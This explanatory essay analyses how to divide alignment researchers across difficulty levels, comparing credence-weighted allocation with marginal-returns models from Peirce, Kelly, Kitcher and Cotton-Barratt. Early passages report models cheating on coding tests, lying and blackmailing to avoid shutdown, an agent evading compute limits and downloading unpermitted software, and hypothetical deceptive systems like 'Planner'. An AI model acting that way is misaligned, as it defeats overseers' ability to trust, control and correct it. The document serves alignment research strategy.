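# Dividing alignment research by marginal returns or by credence in each difficulty level

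## How beliefs about alignment difficulty became a rule for dividing researchers

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Developers already work on it for every commercial chatbot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for instance, people compare a model's answers, and further training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. The method works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a strategy statement from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses a chess analogy to explain why people may lose this ability as systems improve. A novice has little hope of spotting a grandmaster's bad moves, and anyone who supervises a system more capable than human experts is in the same position.

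Alignment researchers have to choose what to work on without knowing how hard alignment will be. They group their work into agendas, which are research programmes that share a method and a picture of what could go wrong. Some agendas would succeed only if alignment is fairly easy, while others aim to succeed even if it is very hard, but usually involve slower and more speculative work. One proposal is to divide researchers in proportion to the probability of each difficulty level, so that if alignment is probably hard, most researchers work on the hard case. The opposing view is that researchers should go wherever one more of them would do the most good, which may not be the most probable case.

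### Why estimates of difficulty differ

People who disagree about alignment difficulty often accept the same facts about existing models. Most of their disagreement is about systems that nobody had built when they wrote down their views.

Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, interprets those facts hopefully. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, grew nervous in early 2025, when new models cheated on coding tests, lied, and mostly proved willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's best measure of such behaviour uses one AI agent to provoke a model into misbehaving and another model to judge the result. On that measure, the Claude models of September and November 2025 did much better than those of May. Fairly simple additions to the training data reduced blackmail-type failures to roughly zero. But Leike conceded that this was alignment "on easy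 mode", because people could still read and understand what the models produced.

Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, starts from much the same evidence and ends up more worried. Evan Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, had listed three ways that a model might come to have bad goals at the beginning of 2024, with a probability of catastrophe for each:

- 5–10% for pre-training, the stage at which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text;
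- 10–15% for later training that accidentally favours a misaligned "persona", or character, among the many that the model can imitate;
- 20–25% for training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, where gathering money and power helps a system score well.

By late 2025 Hubinger had cut the first figure to 1–5%, because larger models had not gone wrong in that way. The third worry had barely changed, because developers had done so little training of that kind. Good behaviour from models without such training is weak evidence of how models will behave after it.

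Figures like these are credences, the probabilities that people assign to claims. Someone with a credence of 75% that alignment is hard should think $75 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it is. Because credences describe beliefs, two people can look at the same models and hold very different ones without either making an arithmetical error. Credences can also change a lot in a short time. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, a survey of researchers' opinions from early 2026, reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his credence that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

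Estimates of alignment difficulty depend a good deal on whether developers will get second chances. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who, according to Transformer, quit an AI safety job because more speculative alignment work seemed pointless, thinks they will because AI improves smoothly, no single new model will gain a decisive advantage, and people can learn from each failure. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects they won't, and in *A central AI alignment problem* predicts a "sharp left turn", when systems start to work very well in domains far beyond their training and alignment methods that had worked until then stop working. Years of well-behaved models would look the same under either view, which is why experience with current systems has narrowed the disagreement less than one might hope.

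### The difficulty scale

In 2023 Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a sketch that places these views on a single line from "trivial" to "impossible". Between the ends are the steam engine, the Apollo programme, and P versus NP, the unsolved question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Optimists put most of their probability near the steam engine, and pessimists put most of theirs past Apollo. Olah described the average view inside Anthropic at the time as close to "a uniform prior over possibilities", which treats no stretch of the line as much more likely than any other. Anthropic also divided the line into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios, and described safety in the pessimistic ones as "an essentially unsolvable problem". An even spread over the three would give the pessimistic scenarios a third of the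 probability.

The landmarks are vague. *How hard a problem is alignment?*, a forum essay from early 2026, tries to convert them into person-years, mostly using rough estimates from AI models. It estimates that making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, that rocketry up to the end of Apollo took about three and a half million, and that AI safety had used between 3,600 and 27,000. These estimates are too rough to rely on heavily, but they suggest that the scale doesn't measure the same thing throughout. P versus NP sits beyond Apollo, yet mathematicians have spent only 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on it, less than a five-hundredth of Apollo's total. The scale roughly measures how much work a problem needs up to Apollo, but beyond that it measures how badly the problem needs an idea that nobody has had, and hiring more people is a much less dependable way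 to get one.

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) replaced the landmarks with techniques. Each level is defined by the technique that would be enough to align AI capable of transforming the world, and each technique is supposed to handle everything the earlier ones handle and more.

| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training with no special precautions ("alignment by default") |
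| 2 | RLHF, done diligently |
| 3 | Constitutional AI, which adds feedback from AI models to feedback from people |
| 4 | Scalable oversight: methods that let people supervise work they could not judge unaided |
| 5 | Scalable oversight, with AI systems doing research on how to improve it |
| 6 | Oversight that also inspects what happens inside the system |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained systems, to learn how misalignment arises |
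| 8 | A theory, in advance, of how AI systems generalise what they learn |
| 9 | A new kind of AI in place of deep learning |
| 10 | Nothing |

The levels are ranked by difficulty, but the gaps between them aren't measured. Martin suspects there are big jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8. In 2023, the methods that companies actually applied to their best models were between levels 2 and 3.

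*How difficult is AI Alignment?*, a 2024 follow-up, illustrates the levels with cases. In the easy case, which really happened, developers built a system to carry out research on its own and gave it the crude goal of completing the research. It tried to get around the limits on its computing time and to download software it had no permission to use. It didn't try to hide any of this, and the developers caught it. Failures at level 2 look like this, and the paper compares the research that addresses them to high-stakes debugging: giving better feedback, testing edge cases, reporting incidents and patching what breaks.

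The example for level 6 is an imaginary factory scheduler called Planner, which has come to want more computing power through a quirk of training. Planner produces excellent schedules while it studies the factory's network for a weakness, and it passes up small gains because it is waiting for a win it can be sure of. Rewarding good behaviour does not help, since the behaviour is already good. The research that fits is interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, which might reveal the plan before Planner acts on it.

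At level 8 that hope fails too. In another of the follow-up's invented cases, a company spends years removing deception from its systems and succeeds with all of them up to human-level intelligence. It then applies the same methods to a more advanced system, which is deceptive in ways the methods do not catch. The company has learned the wrong lessons from trial and error on weaker systems. It would have needed a theoretical understanding of how the more advanced system generalises before building it, so people who take level 8 seriously tend to favour theory.

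A hard world is a possible world in which the true difficulty of alignment is at the hard end of the scale. Writers draw the boundary in different places, but level 8 and above is a fair reading of Martin's table. A hard-world agenda is a research programme meant to work even if alignment is that hard.

### From a scale to a headcount

Researchers cannot decide what to work on from a scale of difficulty alone. Olah suggested supporting any method that would reduce risk in some scenarios and would not get done otherwise. But according to *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, if the true difficulty is level 7, better RLHF may make things worse by mainly producing systems that look safe and sell well. In a footnote at the end, the paper leaves open whether someone could model the best allocation of resources given a person's uncertainty about the level.

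The follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, sketches four distributions of credence across the difficulty levels and the priorities that seem to follow from each, but it doesn't quantify how to divide effort. Someone who thinks low levels are most likely but keeps some probability on very high ones, as many AI companies say they do, can start with the most likely problems and then move to harder ones. A wider distribution shifts attention to the middle levels. People who put nearly all their credence on the highest levels, including many who want a pause in AI development, have little reason to work on the middle levels except as preparation, and may regard RLHF as harmful. The fourth distribution has two peaks, one low and one high. According to the paper, the strategy for this group is less clear, though there is a case for pursuing theoretical work on very hard alignment alongside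 near-term methods.

A post on a forum for alignment researchers suggests, as a heuristic, that the field divide its work according to its probability distribution over the difficulty levels. The post's example gives 75% to alignment being hard, 20% to its being easy and 5% to its being solved by default, and concludes that 75% of intellectual labour should go into the hard case. Under this rule, called credence-weighted allocation, a level with credence *p* gets *p* × *N* of the field's *N* researchers.

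The author, who believes alignment is "very, very hard", qualifies the rule in two ways. The first concerns timelines, or how long is left before very powerful AI arrives. With enough time, the field might as well put everyone on the hard case, because a solution that works there should work in easier worlds too. The author treats this as a fantasy and concedes that hard-world agendas will probably take too long to matter. The author still supports them because in some worlds they would deliver in time, provided that people start now and keep going. The second qualification concerns personal fit. A researcher who can make progress on the easy version of the problem but not the hard version should stay with the easy one, whatever the credences are.

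The rule appeals to people because it guards against avoidable failures. Suppose alignment is very hard and a particular agenda would have solved it, but nobody worked on that agenda because everyone was busy with something more practical. That would be a stupid way to fail, especially for a field whose members mostly expected the problem to be hard. The post applies the same reasoning to less difficult cases. Some researchers design safeguards that limit the damage a deceptive but not yet superintelligent model can do. Pessimists may think this work doomed and optimists may think it overkill. If both groups neglect it for those reasons and it turns out to be exactly what people needed, the result is another avoidable failure. The rule also works as a check on motives, since researchers who call the problem hard and then work on something else invite the suspicion that they are avoiding the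 hard part.

But all of this supports covering every level, and gives very little guidance on how many people each level should get. With even one researcher on the hard case, somebody would be trying. Ten or forty would presumably be better, but the foolishness of leaving a world uncovered is not a reason to choose 75 in particular. Matching shares to credences is exactly the right policy under some conditions, and someone who wants the rule has to argue that those conditions hold.

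The post draws its conclusion only for the 75%, but the same arithmetic applies to the rest. Out of 100 researchers, 75 would work on the hard case, 20 on the easy case, and 5 on the case in which alignment is solved by default. The problem with this division is clearer for the last five, who would have nothing to fix, because in that case ordinary training produces systems that behave well. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* recommends more work on misuse and economic disruption if alignment is easy, and the five could usefully do that, but it is not alignment research.

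The author surely did not mean to employ five people on a solved problem, and an easy fix is to share the five between the other two groups in proportion to their current sizes, which gives about 79 and 21. But this moves them because work on a solved problem achieves nothing, while everyone's credences stay the same, and the rule divides researchers by credence alone. The same objection applies to level 10, at the other end of the scale, since no amount of alignment research helps if alignment is impossible. And if a level should lose all its researchers because work there achieves nothing, it is hard to see why a level where work achieves only a little should keep its full share.

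Suppose a field has 75% credence that alignment is hard, but only 20 of every 100 researchers work on hard-world agendas. The credence-weighted rule would assign 75 of every 100 to those agendas, 55 more than the field has. Could the field hold those beliefs and still be right to divide its researchers this way?

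## When dividing researchers in proportion to credence is the best policy

A field could divide its researchers in proportion to its credence in each difficulty level, but whether it should depends on how much one more researcher would add to each agenda. Credence is only part of that. Someone who joins an agenda aimed at a probable difficulty level may add very little, because the agenda already has plenty of people or because nobody on it is making progress. Economists have a standard way to weigh these considerations, since the problem has the same form as dividing a fixed budget among several uses.

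### Equal marginal returns

Suppose a field has *N* researchers. For each difficulty level, let *c* be the field's credence that this level is the true one, *v* the value of solving alignment if it is, and *f*(*x*) the return function, here the chance that *x* researchers solve it. The field wants headcounts *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, adding up to *N*, that make this sum as large as possible:

*c*₁ × *v*₁ × *f*₁(*x*₁) + *c*₂ × *v*₂ × *f*₂(*x*₂) + …

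Only one difficulty level can be correct, so adding the terms doesn't double-count anything. But the sum treats work aimed at one level as useless at the others, which slightly undervalues hard-world agendas if their solutions would also work in easier worlds.

If moving one researcher between agendas would help the agenda they join more than it hurts the one they leave, the division can be improved. In the best division no such move helps, so the marginal return, *c* × *v* × *f*′(*x*), must be equal across all agendas that have researchers, regardless of how much each has already achieved. Here *f*′(*x*) is the rise in the chance of success from one more researcher. An agenda can be left empty only if its first researcher would add no more than the last researcher adds elsewhere.

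This idea is almost as old as marginal analysis. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1879), in *Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research*, asked how to get the most valuable addition to knowledge from a fixed amount of money, time and energy. Peirce defined the "economic urgency" of a study as the usefulness of a small gain in accuracy divided by its cost. Peirce argued that resources should go to the most urgent study until its urgency falls to that of the next one, and then both should continue together. Eventually many studies will be running at once "with such relative energies as to keep the urgency-fraction of equal values". For two studies, Peirce also solved the problem with a graph in which a horizontal line represents the whole budget, a curve of falling urgency starts from each end, and the point where the curves cross marks the best division.

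In Peirce's formula, halving the error that remains in a result makes further work on it between 8 and 16 times less urgent, because early gains take fewer resources and are more useful than later ones. Peirce's example was the chemist William Wollaston, who made important discoveries with a few test tubes on a tea-tray, while a thousand later chemists with elaborate equipment found nothing of comparable interest. Years later, Peirce looked back on the paper and recommended continuing studies that already had trained people and working instruments, but putting new money mainly into new fields.

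*The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* (Mapping Ignorance, 2013) equates economic urgency with what economists now call marginal utility, and reports that the note went almost unnoticed for about a century. Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, thinks there is a case for calling the note the first piece of modern scientific research in economics.

### Four return functions

Peirce's condition can't be solved until the return functions are specified. *Saturating the Difficulty Levels of Alignment*, the forum post that proposed the credence-weighted rule, uses example credences of 75% (hard), 20% (easy) and 5% (solved by default). Suppose there are 100 researchers and every level has the same stakes and return function. Using the same return function overstates the value of research at the solved-by-default level, where there is nothing left to solve, but it makes the results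 easy to compare with the post's.

| Chance of success grows with | When the headcount doubles, the marginal return | Best division (hard / easy / default) |
|---|---|---|
| the headcount *x* (constant returns) | stays the same | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| the square root of *x* | falls to about 71% | 93 / 7 / 0 |
| the logarithm of *x* | falls to a half | 75 / 20 / 5 |
| −1/*x* | falls to a quarter | 56 / 29 / 15 |

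The last three rows come from one formula. If the marginal return at each level falls in proportion to 1/*x*ᵃ, where *x* is the headcount, the best division makes *c*/*x*ᵃ equal across levels, where *c* is the credence. Each headcount is then proportional to *c* raised to the power 1/*a*. For square-root returns, *a* is ½, so the field should divide its researchers in proportion to the squares of its credences (0.5625, 0.04 and 0.0025). For −1/*x*, *a* is 2, so it should use their square roots. The best shares equal the credences only when returns are logarithmic, where *a* is 1. The forum post offers its rule for any uncertain property of alignment plans, not just the difficulty they can handle, and each of those uses also requires logarithmic returns.

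With constant returns, the credence-weighted rule is the error psychologists call probability matching. Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022), in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, explain it with two buttons, one of which gives a reward on 70% of trials and the other on the remaining 30%. Someone who always presses the better button wins 70% of the time, while someone who presses it on 70% of trials wins only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). In their experiments with two options, adult humans tended to match or nearly match, although Guinea baboons mostly learned to stick with the better one. *Lawful Uncertainty*, an essay about similar experiments with coloured cards, suggests that people who see mostly blue cards and some red assume the best guesses must have the same mix. A headcount of 75/20/5 similarly copies the field's credences. If it took exactly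 100 people to be sure of solving alignment at any one level, and each contributed equally, that headcount would give a 60.5% chance of success, compared with 75% if everyone worked on the hard case.

Gamblers have a good reason to divide their money in proportion to probabilities, but only in special circumstances. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, considers a gambler who gets tips through an unreliable private wire. Staking everything on the most likely outcome on every bet maximises the gambler's expected wealth, but almost certainly leads to ruin eventually. Kelly's gambler instead maximises the long-run growth rate of their capital, which means maximising the expected logarithm of capital at every bet. A sum of terms *X* × log *Y*, with the total of the *Y*s fixed, is largest when each *Y* is proportional to its *X*, so with probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5%,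 the gambler stakes those same fractions of their money.

This gambler can ignore the bookmaker's odds, so long as the bookmaker takes no cut. Better odds on an outcome multiply its payout, which adds a constant to the logarithm and doesn't change the best stakes. The same algebra would apply to a field with logarithmic returns. If each researcher on the hard case were only a tenth as productive as a researcher on the easy one, the return on the hard case would be log(*x*/10) = log *x* − log 10, and the best division would stay the same. Leaving out how productive people are on each agenda, as the rule does, would therefore be harmless with logarithmic returns, but it is a mistake under almost any other return function.

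But the logarithm in Kelly's problem comes from reinvesting the winnings. Kelly imagines a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest what he wins. He should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. The number of alignment researchers doesn't multiply when their agenda turns out to address the true difficulty level, so Kelly's argument doesn't apply to them. The case for dividing researchers in proportion to credence must instead rest on logarithmic returns to research itself, which would hold if each doubling of a team added about as much value as the last.

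Returns of the form −1/*x* arise when the goal is to shorten a search. If each of *x* researchers has the same small chance of finding the answer each month, the average wait is proportional to 1/*x*. Press's *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* analyzes the corresponding problem in security screening. Checking people in proportion to their prior probability of being guilty is no more efficient than picking them at random, because officers keep stopping the same suspicious-looking innocent people. Sampling in proportion to the square root of that probability is best.

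The same thing happens with three difficulty levels. A 75/20/5 division gives an average wait of 3% of the time one researcher would need alone, and so does a division into equal thirds. The square-root division of 56/29/15 reduces it to about 2.4%. A field that mainly wanted a quick answer would do no better by dividing researchers in proportion to credence than by ignoring its credences.

People can also use this reasoning to infer beliefs from headcounts. Suppes (1982), in *Rational Allocation of Resources to Scientific Research*, did so with Pakistan's research budget for 1966–67, which gave 19.2 million rupees to industrial research, 19.4 million to atomic energy and 18 million to agriculture. Suppes assumed that returns were logarithmic and that the division was the best possible. On those assumptions, the government's weights for the three were 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32, the same as their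 shares of the money. Suppes thought the logarithm "not wholly unrealistic" but conceded that it might be too simple.

If 20 of a field's 100 researchers work on hard-world agendas and the rest on easier ones, Suppes's method would imply 20% credence that alignment is hard. Square-root returns would imply 33%, and −1/*x* returns only 6%. No other return function would bring the figure to 75% either, as long as both agendas shared it and each extra researcher added less than the one before. The marginal return on the more probable level starts higher, so it takes more people to bring it down to the other level's. With equal stakes, a field that is 75% confident of a hard problem can justify putting a minority of its people on it only if the agendas respond differently to extra people, or if an agenda needs a minimum number of people to make progress.

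### Kitcher's two methods

None of the four functions can be right across the whole range, because a chance of success has to stay between 0 and 1. *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, by the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990), uses a function that does. In Kitcher's story, many chemists are trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs to rule out structures, or they can guess and build models out of something like toy parts. Everyone agrees that each chemist is more likely to succeed with X-rays. All of them are perfectly rational, so they all use X-rays and are "still working on the problem", which only the toy models would have solved.

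Kitcher gives each method a return function

*p*(1 − e^(−*kn*))

where *n* is the number of people using it. The constant *p* is the method's intrinsic prospects, or its chance of success with unlimited workers, and *k* measures how quickly it responds to effort. If *k* is 0.05, the first worker realises about 5% of the method's prospects, 14 workers realise half of them, and 60 realise 95%. Every worker adds a bit less than the one before, because there is less left to add.

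Suppose *N* chemists choose between two methods with prospects *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the same *k*. Marginal returns are equal when *p*₁*k*e^(−*kn*) = *p*₂*k*e^(−*k*(*N* − *n*)), and taking logarithms gives the best number for the first method:

*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

If this comes to *N* or more, everyone should use the better method. So when *p*₁ is larger, the community should divide only if ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ is less than *kN*. Dividing makes sense if the community is large, if the methods respond quickly to added researchers, or if their prospects are not too far apart.

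To keep the algebra short, Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, which he admits is a substantial assumption. This assumption suits alignment difficulty better than chemistry, since only one difficulty level can be true. We can then use our credence in each level in place of the matching agenda's prospects, provided that each agenda would be sure to succeed at its own level with unlimited people.

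With credences of 75% and 25% and *k* at 0.05 for both agendas, 61 researchers in a field of 100 should work on the hard case and 39 on the easy one. Rewriting the formula as *N*/2 + (ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂)/2*k* shows that the hard case gets half the field plus 11 people, and that the 11 doesn't depend on the size of the field. In a field of 20, everyone should work on the hard case. In a field of 1,000, 511 people should. Dividing researchers in proportion to credence is right for a field of 44, where it gives 33 and 11. As a field like this grows, returns diminish on both agendas, and it matters less which one is more likely to be needed.

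### What each researcher should ask

Kitcher's chemists failed because each asked which method was better and all got the same answer. In another of Kitcher's examples, the evidence one morning in 1787 favours the old phlogiston theory of combustion by 51 to 49, and at noon an experiment by Antoine Lavoisier reverses the figures. If every chemist works on the theory they find more probable, they all switch theories over a two-point shift. Anyone in charge of the chemists would want some of them to follow the evidence more slowly.

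Knowing what their colleagues are doing doesn't help researchers much if they still want to work on the method most likely to succeed. Suppose 99 people already work on the hard agenda from the last example, nobody works on the easy one, and one more person has to choose. The hard agenda will have a 74% chance of succeeding, while the easy agenda would have a 1% chance with a single researcher. But the newcomer would raise the field's overall chance of success about 47 times as much by choosing the easy agenda. Newcomers should compare how much they would raise each agenda's chance of success, which may be less for the agenda that is more likely to succeed.

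Kitcher calls scientists altruistically rational if they are willing to pursue ideas they consider inferior because the community will do better if somebody does. So a selfless researcher with good information might call alignment hard and still work on something else, though some who do this are probably avoiding the hard part. Kitcher also finds that competition for a prize can lead chemists to split roughly in proportion to the two methods' prospects, whether or not that is the best split.

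Selfless researchers still need the right information, and Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, doubt that scientists usually have it. They simulated 500 scientists who chose between two equally valuable projects, one of which needed more people to realise its potential. Each scientist joined whichever project would gain more from their work, judging by the colleagues they could see. When everyone could see everyone else, most joined the harder project, which was correct for a community of that size. As their view of each other shrank, more of them chose the easier project because they underestimated how crowded it was. The scientists were spread over a square 35 units across, with opposite edges joined. When they could see no further than 12 units, most chose the easier project, and below 7 units nobody worked on the harder one. If alignment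 researchers have a similarly poor view of their field, following their own estimates of marginal return could leave too few people working on the hard case, even if everyone acts in good faith.

### Agendas that need a critical mass

Some research gets going only once enough people are doing it. Peirce's later notes describe the early stages of research this way: "the first increments cost more than they come to". Kitcher models the idea with an S-shaped return function. Let *M* be the number of people who can realise all of a method's prospects. With *n* people, where *n* is less than *M*, the chance of success is

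*p*(3*n*²/*M*² − 2*n*³/*M*³)

and with *M* or more it is simply *p*. If *M* is 100, the first 10 people realise less than 3% of the method's prospects, but the 10 who take it from 45 people to 55 realise 15%.

The best division depends mainly on how *M* compares with the size of the field. Take 100 researchers and credences of 75% and 25% again. If each agenda needs 40 people, both can have 40, and the other 20 can go anywhere. If each needs 60, the best division is 56 and 44 rather than 60 and 40, because the last four people on a nearly full agenda add less than they would on the other one. If each needs 100 or more, all the researchers should work on the hard case. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* similarly argues that society should usually fund several parallel projects, but only one if increasing returns outweigh the benefits of diversification.

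The test of equal marginal returns also fails when agendas need a critical mass of researchers. Suppose that each agenda needs 200 people and the field still has only 100. Marginal returns are about equal when 18 people work on the hard case and 82 on the easy one, but this is the worst possible division. It gives a 10.9% chance of success, compared with 12.5% if everyone works on the easy case and 37.5% if everyone works on the hard case. Moving one person in either direction would do almost nothing, so the researchers might well conclude that they had the balance right. They would discover the mistake only if they considered moving dozens of people at once. The test identifies the best division only when each extra researcher adds less than the one before.

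### Agendas that respond at different speeds

In Kitcher's worked cases both methods respond equally quickly, which is doubtful for alignment agendas. People who improve RLHF can test an idea on a current model, while people who want a theory of how future systems will generalise may work for years without knowing whether they are getting closer. Kitcher's exponential function can allow for this if each agenda has its own *k*. With *h* for hard and *e* for easy, the best number of people for the hard agenda becomes

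*n* = (*k*ₑ*N* + ln(*c*ₕ*k*ₕ) − ln(*c*ₑ*k*ₑ)) / (*k*ₕ + *k*ₑ)

or zero if this is negative. The table below uses 100 researchers, credences of 0.75 and 0.25, and a *k* of 0.05 for the easy agenda throughout. Its last three columns give the overall chance of success for the best division, for the credence-weighted one, and for the field that has only 20 people on the hard case.

| *k* of the hard agenda | Best number on the hard agenda | Chance with the best division | Chance with 75 on the hard agenda | Chance with 20 on the hard agenda |
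|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 61 | 92.9% | 91.1% | 72.0% |
| 0.01 | 75 | 57.4% | 57.4% | 38.1% |
| 0.005 | 69 | 41.6% | 41.3% | 31.7% |
| 0.001 | 43 | 26.7% | 23.3% | 26.0% |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 24.8% | 18.4% | 24.7% |

The best number of people for the hard agenda rises at first as *k* falls. When the agenda becomes five times less responsive, it should get 14 more people, because *k* has two effects. A lower *k* makes the first researcher less useful, but the agenda also takes longer to saturate, so the sixtieth researcher may be more useful than before. When *k* is 0.05, 60 people on the hard agenda realise 95% of its prospects, and the next person raises the field's overall chance of success by about 0.2 percentage points. When *k* is 0.01, the same 60 people realise only 45%, and the next person adds about 0.4 points.

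The best number of researchers for the agenda peaks at about 75, when *k* is a little above 0.01. At lower values of *k*, the agenda is so slow that saturation hardly matters, but each researcher adds so little that the best number falls. At 0.001, the sixty-first person would add less than 0.1 points. At 0.0001, the agenda would need almost 7,000 people to realise half its prospects, and even its first researcher would do more good as the hundredth person on the easy agenda.

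So a hard-world agenda that is less tractable than its rival can deserve more people than it would if the two were equally tractable. Slow progress on the hard case is a reason to do less of it only when the slowness is extreme, and the table gives some idea of how extreme. The field with 20 people on the hard case does much worse than the credence-weighted field when the two agendas are equally tractable. It does better only when the hard agenda's *k* is below about 0.0018, roughly a twenty-eighth of the easy agenda's.

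Assigning 20 researchers to the hard agenda would be best only if *k* were about 0.0003, in which case the first researcher on that agenda would achieve about 1/160 as much at the hard level as the first researcher on the easy agenda would at the easy level. Even then, moving all 20 to the easy agenda would lower the field's chance of success by less than 0.2 percentage points, while raising the 20 to 75, as the credence-weighted rule requires, would lower it by more than 5.

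## Importance, tractability and neglectedness at the margin

Nobody has measured the return function of any alignment agenda, so constants like Kitcher's *k* can only be guesses. People who compare causes as different as malaria and nuclear war have the same difficulty. Many of them use rough estimates of a problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness as a shortcut.

The usual arithmetic comes from 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, built on an earlier version by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, with help from staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford. Each factor has a unit:

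- importance is the good done per 1% of the problem solved;
- tractability is the percentage of the problem solved per 1% increase in effort;
- neglectedness is the percentage increase in effort per extra person.

Multiplying the three gives

(good done / % solved) × (% solved / % more effort) × (% more effort / extra person) = good done / extra person

because "% solved" and "% more effort" each appear once on the top and once on the bottom, and cancel. For example, one more person on an agenda with 50 researchers increases its effort by 2%. If each 1% of extra effort solves 0.1% of the problem, the newcomer solves 0.2% of it. On an agenda with 500 researchers and the same tractability, the newcomer would solve 0.02%. For an alignment agenda, importance also has to include the credence that the difficulty level it addresses is the true one.

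Because the terms cancel, the equation is true of any problem, which is also a weakness. *Against neglectedness* points out that you could also multiply and divide by the number of dragons in Westeros. The framework is informative only if tractability stays about the same as effort grows. Moorhouse (2024), in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, shows that under this assumption, where 1% more effort always solves the same fraction of the problem, each newcomer's contribution is proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is the headcount. Adding up those contributions gives a logarithm, so people who use a small headcount as a multiplier have assumed logarithmic returns, whether or not they meant to.

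### Why ignorance gives logarithmic returns

Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, gives a reason to expect such returns when people know very little about a problem. The model assumes that some amount of effort, *D*, solves the problem completely and that any smaller amount achieves nothing. Cotton-Barratt applies it to problems where people don't know even the order of magnitude of *D*, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. As a rough test, no tenfold range of *D* should contain more than 30% of the probability.

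Someone that uncertain has a broad, smooth distribution for *D* on a logarithmic scale. Cotton-Barratt approximates it with a flat box that runs from the least effort that could plausibly be enough, *x*, to the most that could be needed, *y*. The chance of success by the time people have put in effort *z* is then the fraction of the box they have covered:

ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*)

Suppose an alignment problem could take anywhere from 100 to 100,000 researcher-years, and each doubling of effort within that range is equally likely to be the one that solves it. The range contains about ten doublings, so each adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from 50,000 researcher-years to 100,000 therefore adds as much as going from 100 to 200, though it takes 500 times as much work. Expected returns are logarithmic even though the problem goes from unsolved to solved in a single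 step.

Failure also carries information. If people have put in effort *z* without solving the problem, *D* must be larger than *z*, and the chance that one more unit of effort solves it is

1 / (*z* × ln(*y*/*z*))

After 1,000 unsuccessful researcher-years in the example, the next one has about a 1 in 4,600 chance of succeeding. The box-shaped distribution is crude, but the 1/*z* factor doesn't depend much on its shape. Someone with no idea of the problem's scale would use a Pareto distribution instead and get a constant divided by *z*.

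Many agendas are more like a collection of separate problems than a single one. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, argues that returns to a whole field tend to be logarithmic too, and cites data on drug approvals and the progress of past research. Cotton-Barratt explains why in a companion essay. If a field's problems are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude of difficulty, about as many take 10 to 100 units of effort as take 100 to 1,000. Solving the harder batch takes ten times as much effort and, if harder problems are no more valuable on average, yields roughly the same benefit.

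This argument fails if one discovery is worth far more than the rest, and Cotton-Barratt recommends going back to the box in that case. A theory of how AI systems generalise, the kind of result needed at level 8 of Martin's scale, could well be such a discovery. The logarithmic approximation is also least accurate near the beginning and end of a field. In one of Cotton-Barratt's spreadsheet models, researchers divide their effort equally among 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last. When total effort doubles from 1,000 units to 2,000, the marginal return falls by a factor of 1.4, compared with a factor of 2 under logarithmic returns. With 200 problems it falls by a factor of 1.9, because the field is further from running out of problems.

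### From a chance of success to a value

If one more unit of effort has a *k*/*z* chance of producing a solution this year, and having the solution a year sooner is worth *B*, then that unit is worth

*kB*/*z*

Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the three-factor framework, but *B* matches importance, 1/*z* matches neglectedness, and *k* gives tractability a number. In the box model, that number is

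*k* = θ × *p* / ln(*y*/*z*)

Here *p* is the chance that the problem can be solved with *y* units of effort or fewer. The logarithm reflects how much more work it might take. The correction θ accounts for departures from the box, especially the possibility that nobody is yet within range of a solution.

Cotton-Barratt's worked example is nuclear fusion, with invented but reasonable figures. The world spends $5 billion a year on it, a solution would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and there is a 50% chance of success by the time total effort reaches 100 times today's. Since other people are also paying for fusion research, an extra dollar mainly brings the solution forward, by a fraction of a year equal to one dollar over annual spending. The simplest version of the formula therefore uses annual spending in place of *z*, and with θ at 1 each extra dollar is worth

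0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × ln 100) ≈ $22

The answer depends on the logarithm of the upper limit, so it is not very sensitive to pessimism about that limit. If fusion might need a million times today's effort instead of 100 times, the figure would still be about $7.

Unlike a fusion reactor, which would be useful whenever it arrived, a method of aligning very powerful AI has to arrive before the AI does. Moorhouse's version of the model suits alignment better, because it counts only the value of solving a problem by some deadline. If other people will have put in effort *z*₀ by then, and extra work raises the total to *z*₁, the chance of success goes up by ln(*z*₁/*z*₀) / ln(*y*/*x*). For one extra person this increase is again proportional to 1/*z*₀, so the formula *kB*/*z* still applies if *B* is the value of a solution in time and *z* is all the effort up to the deadline.

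### Break-even tractability

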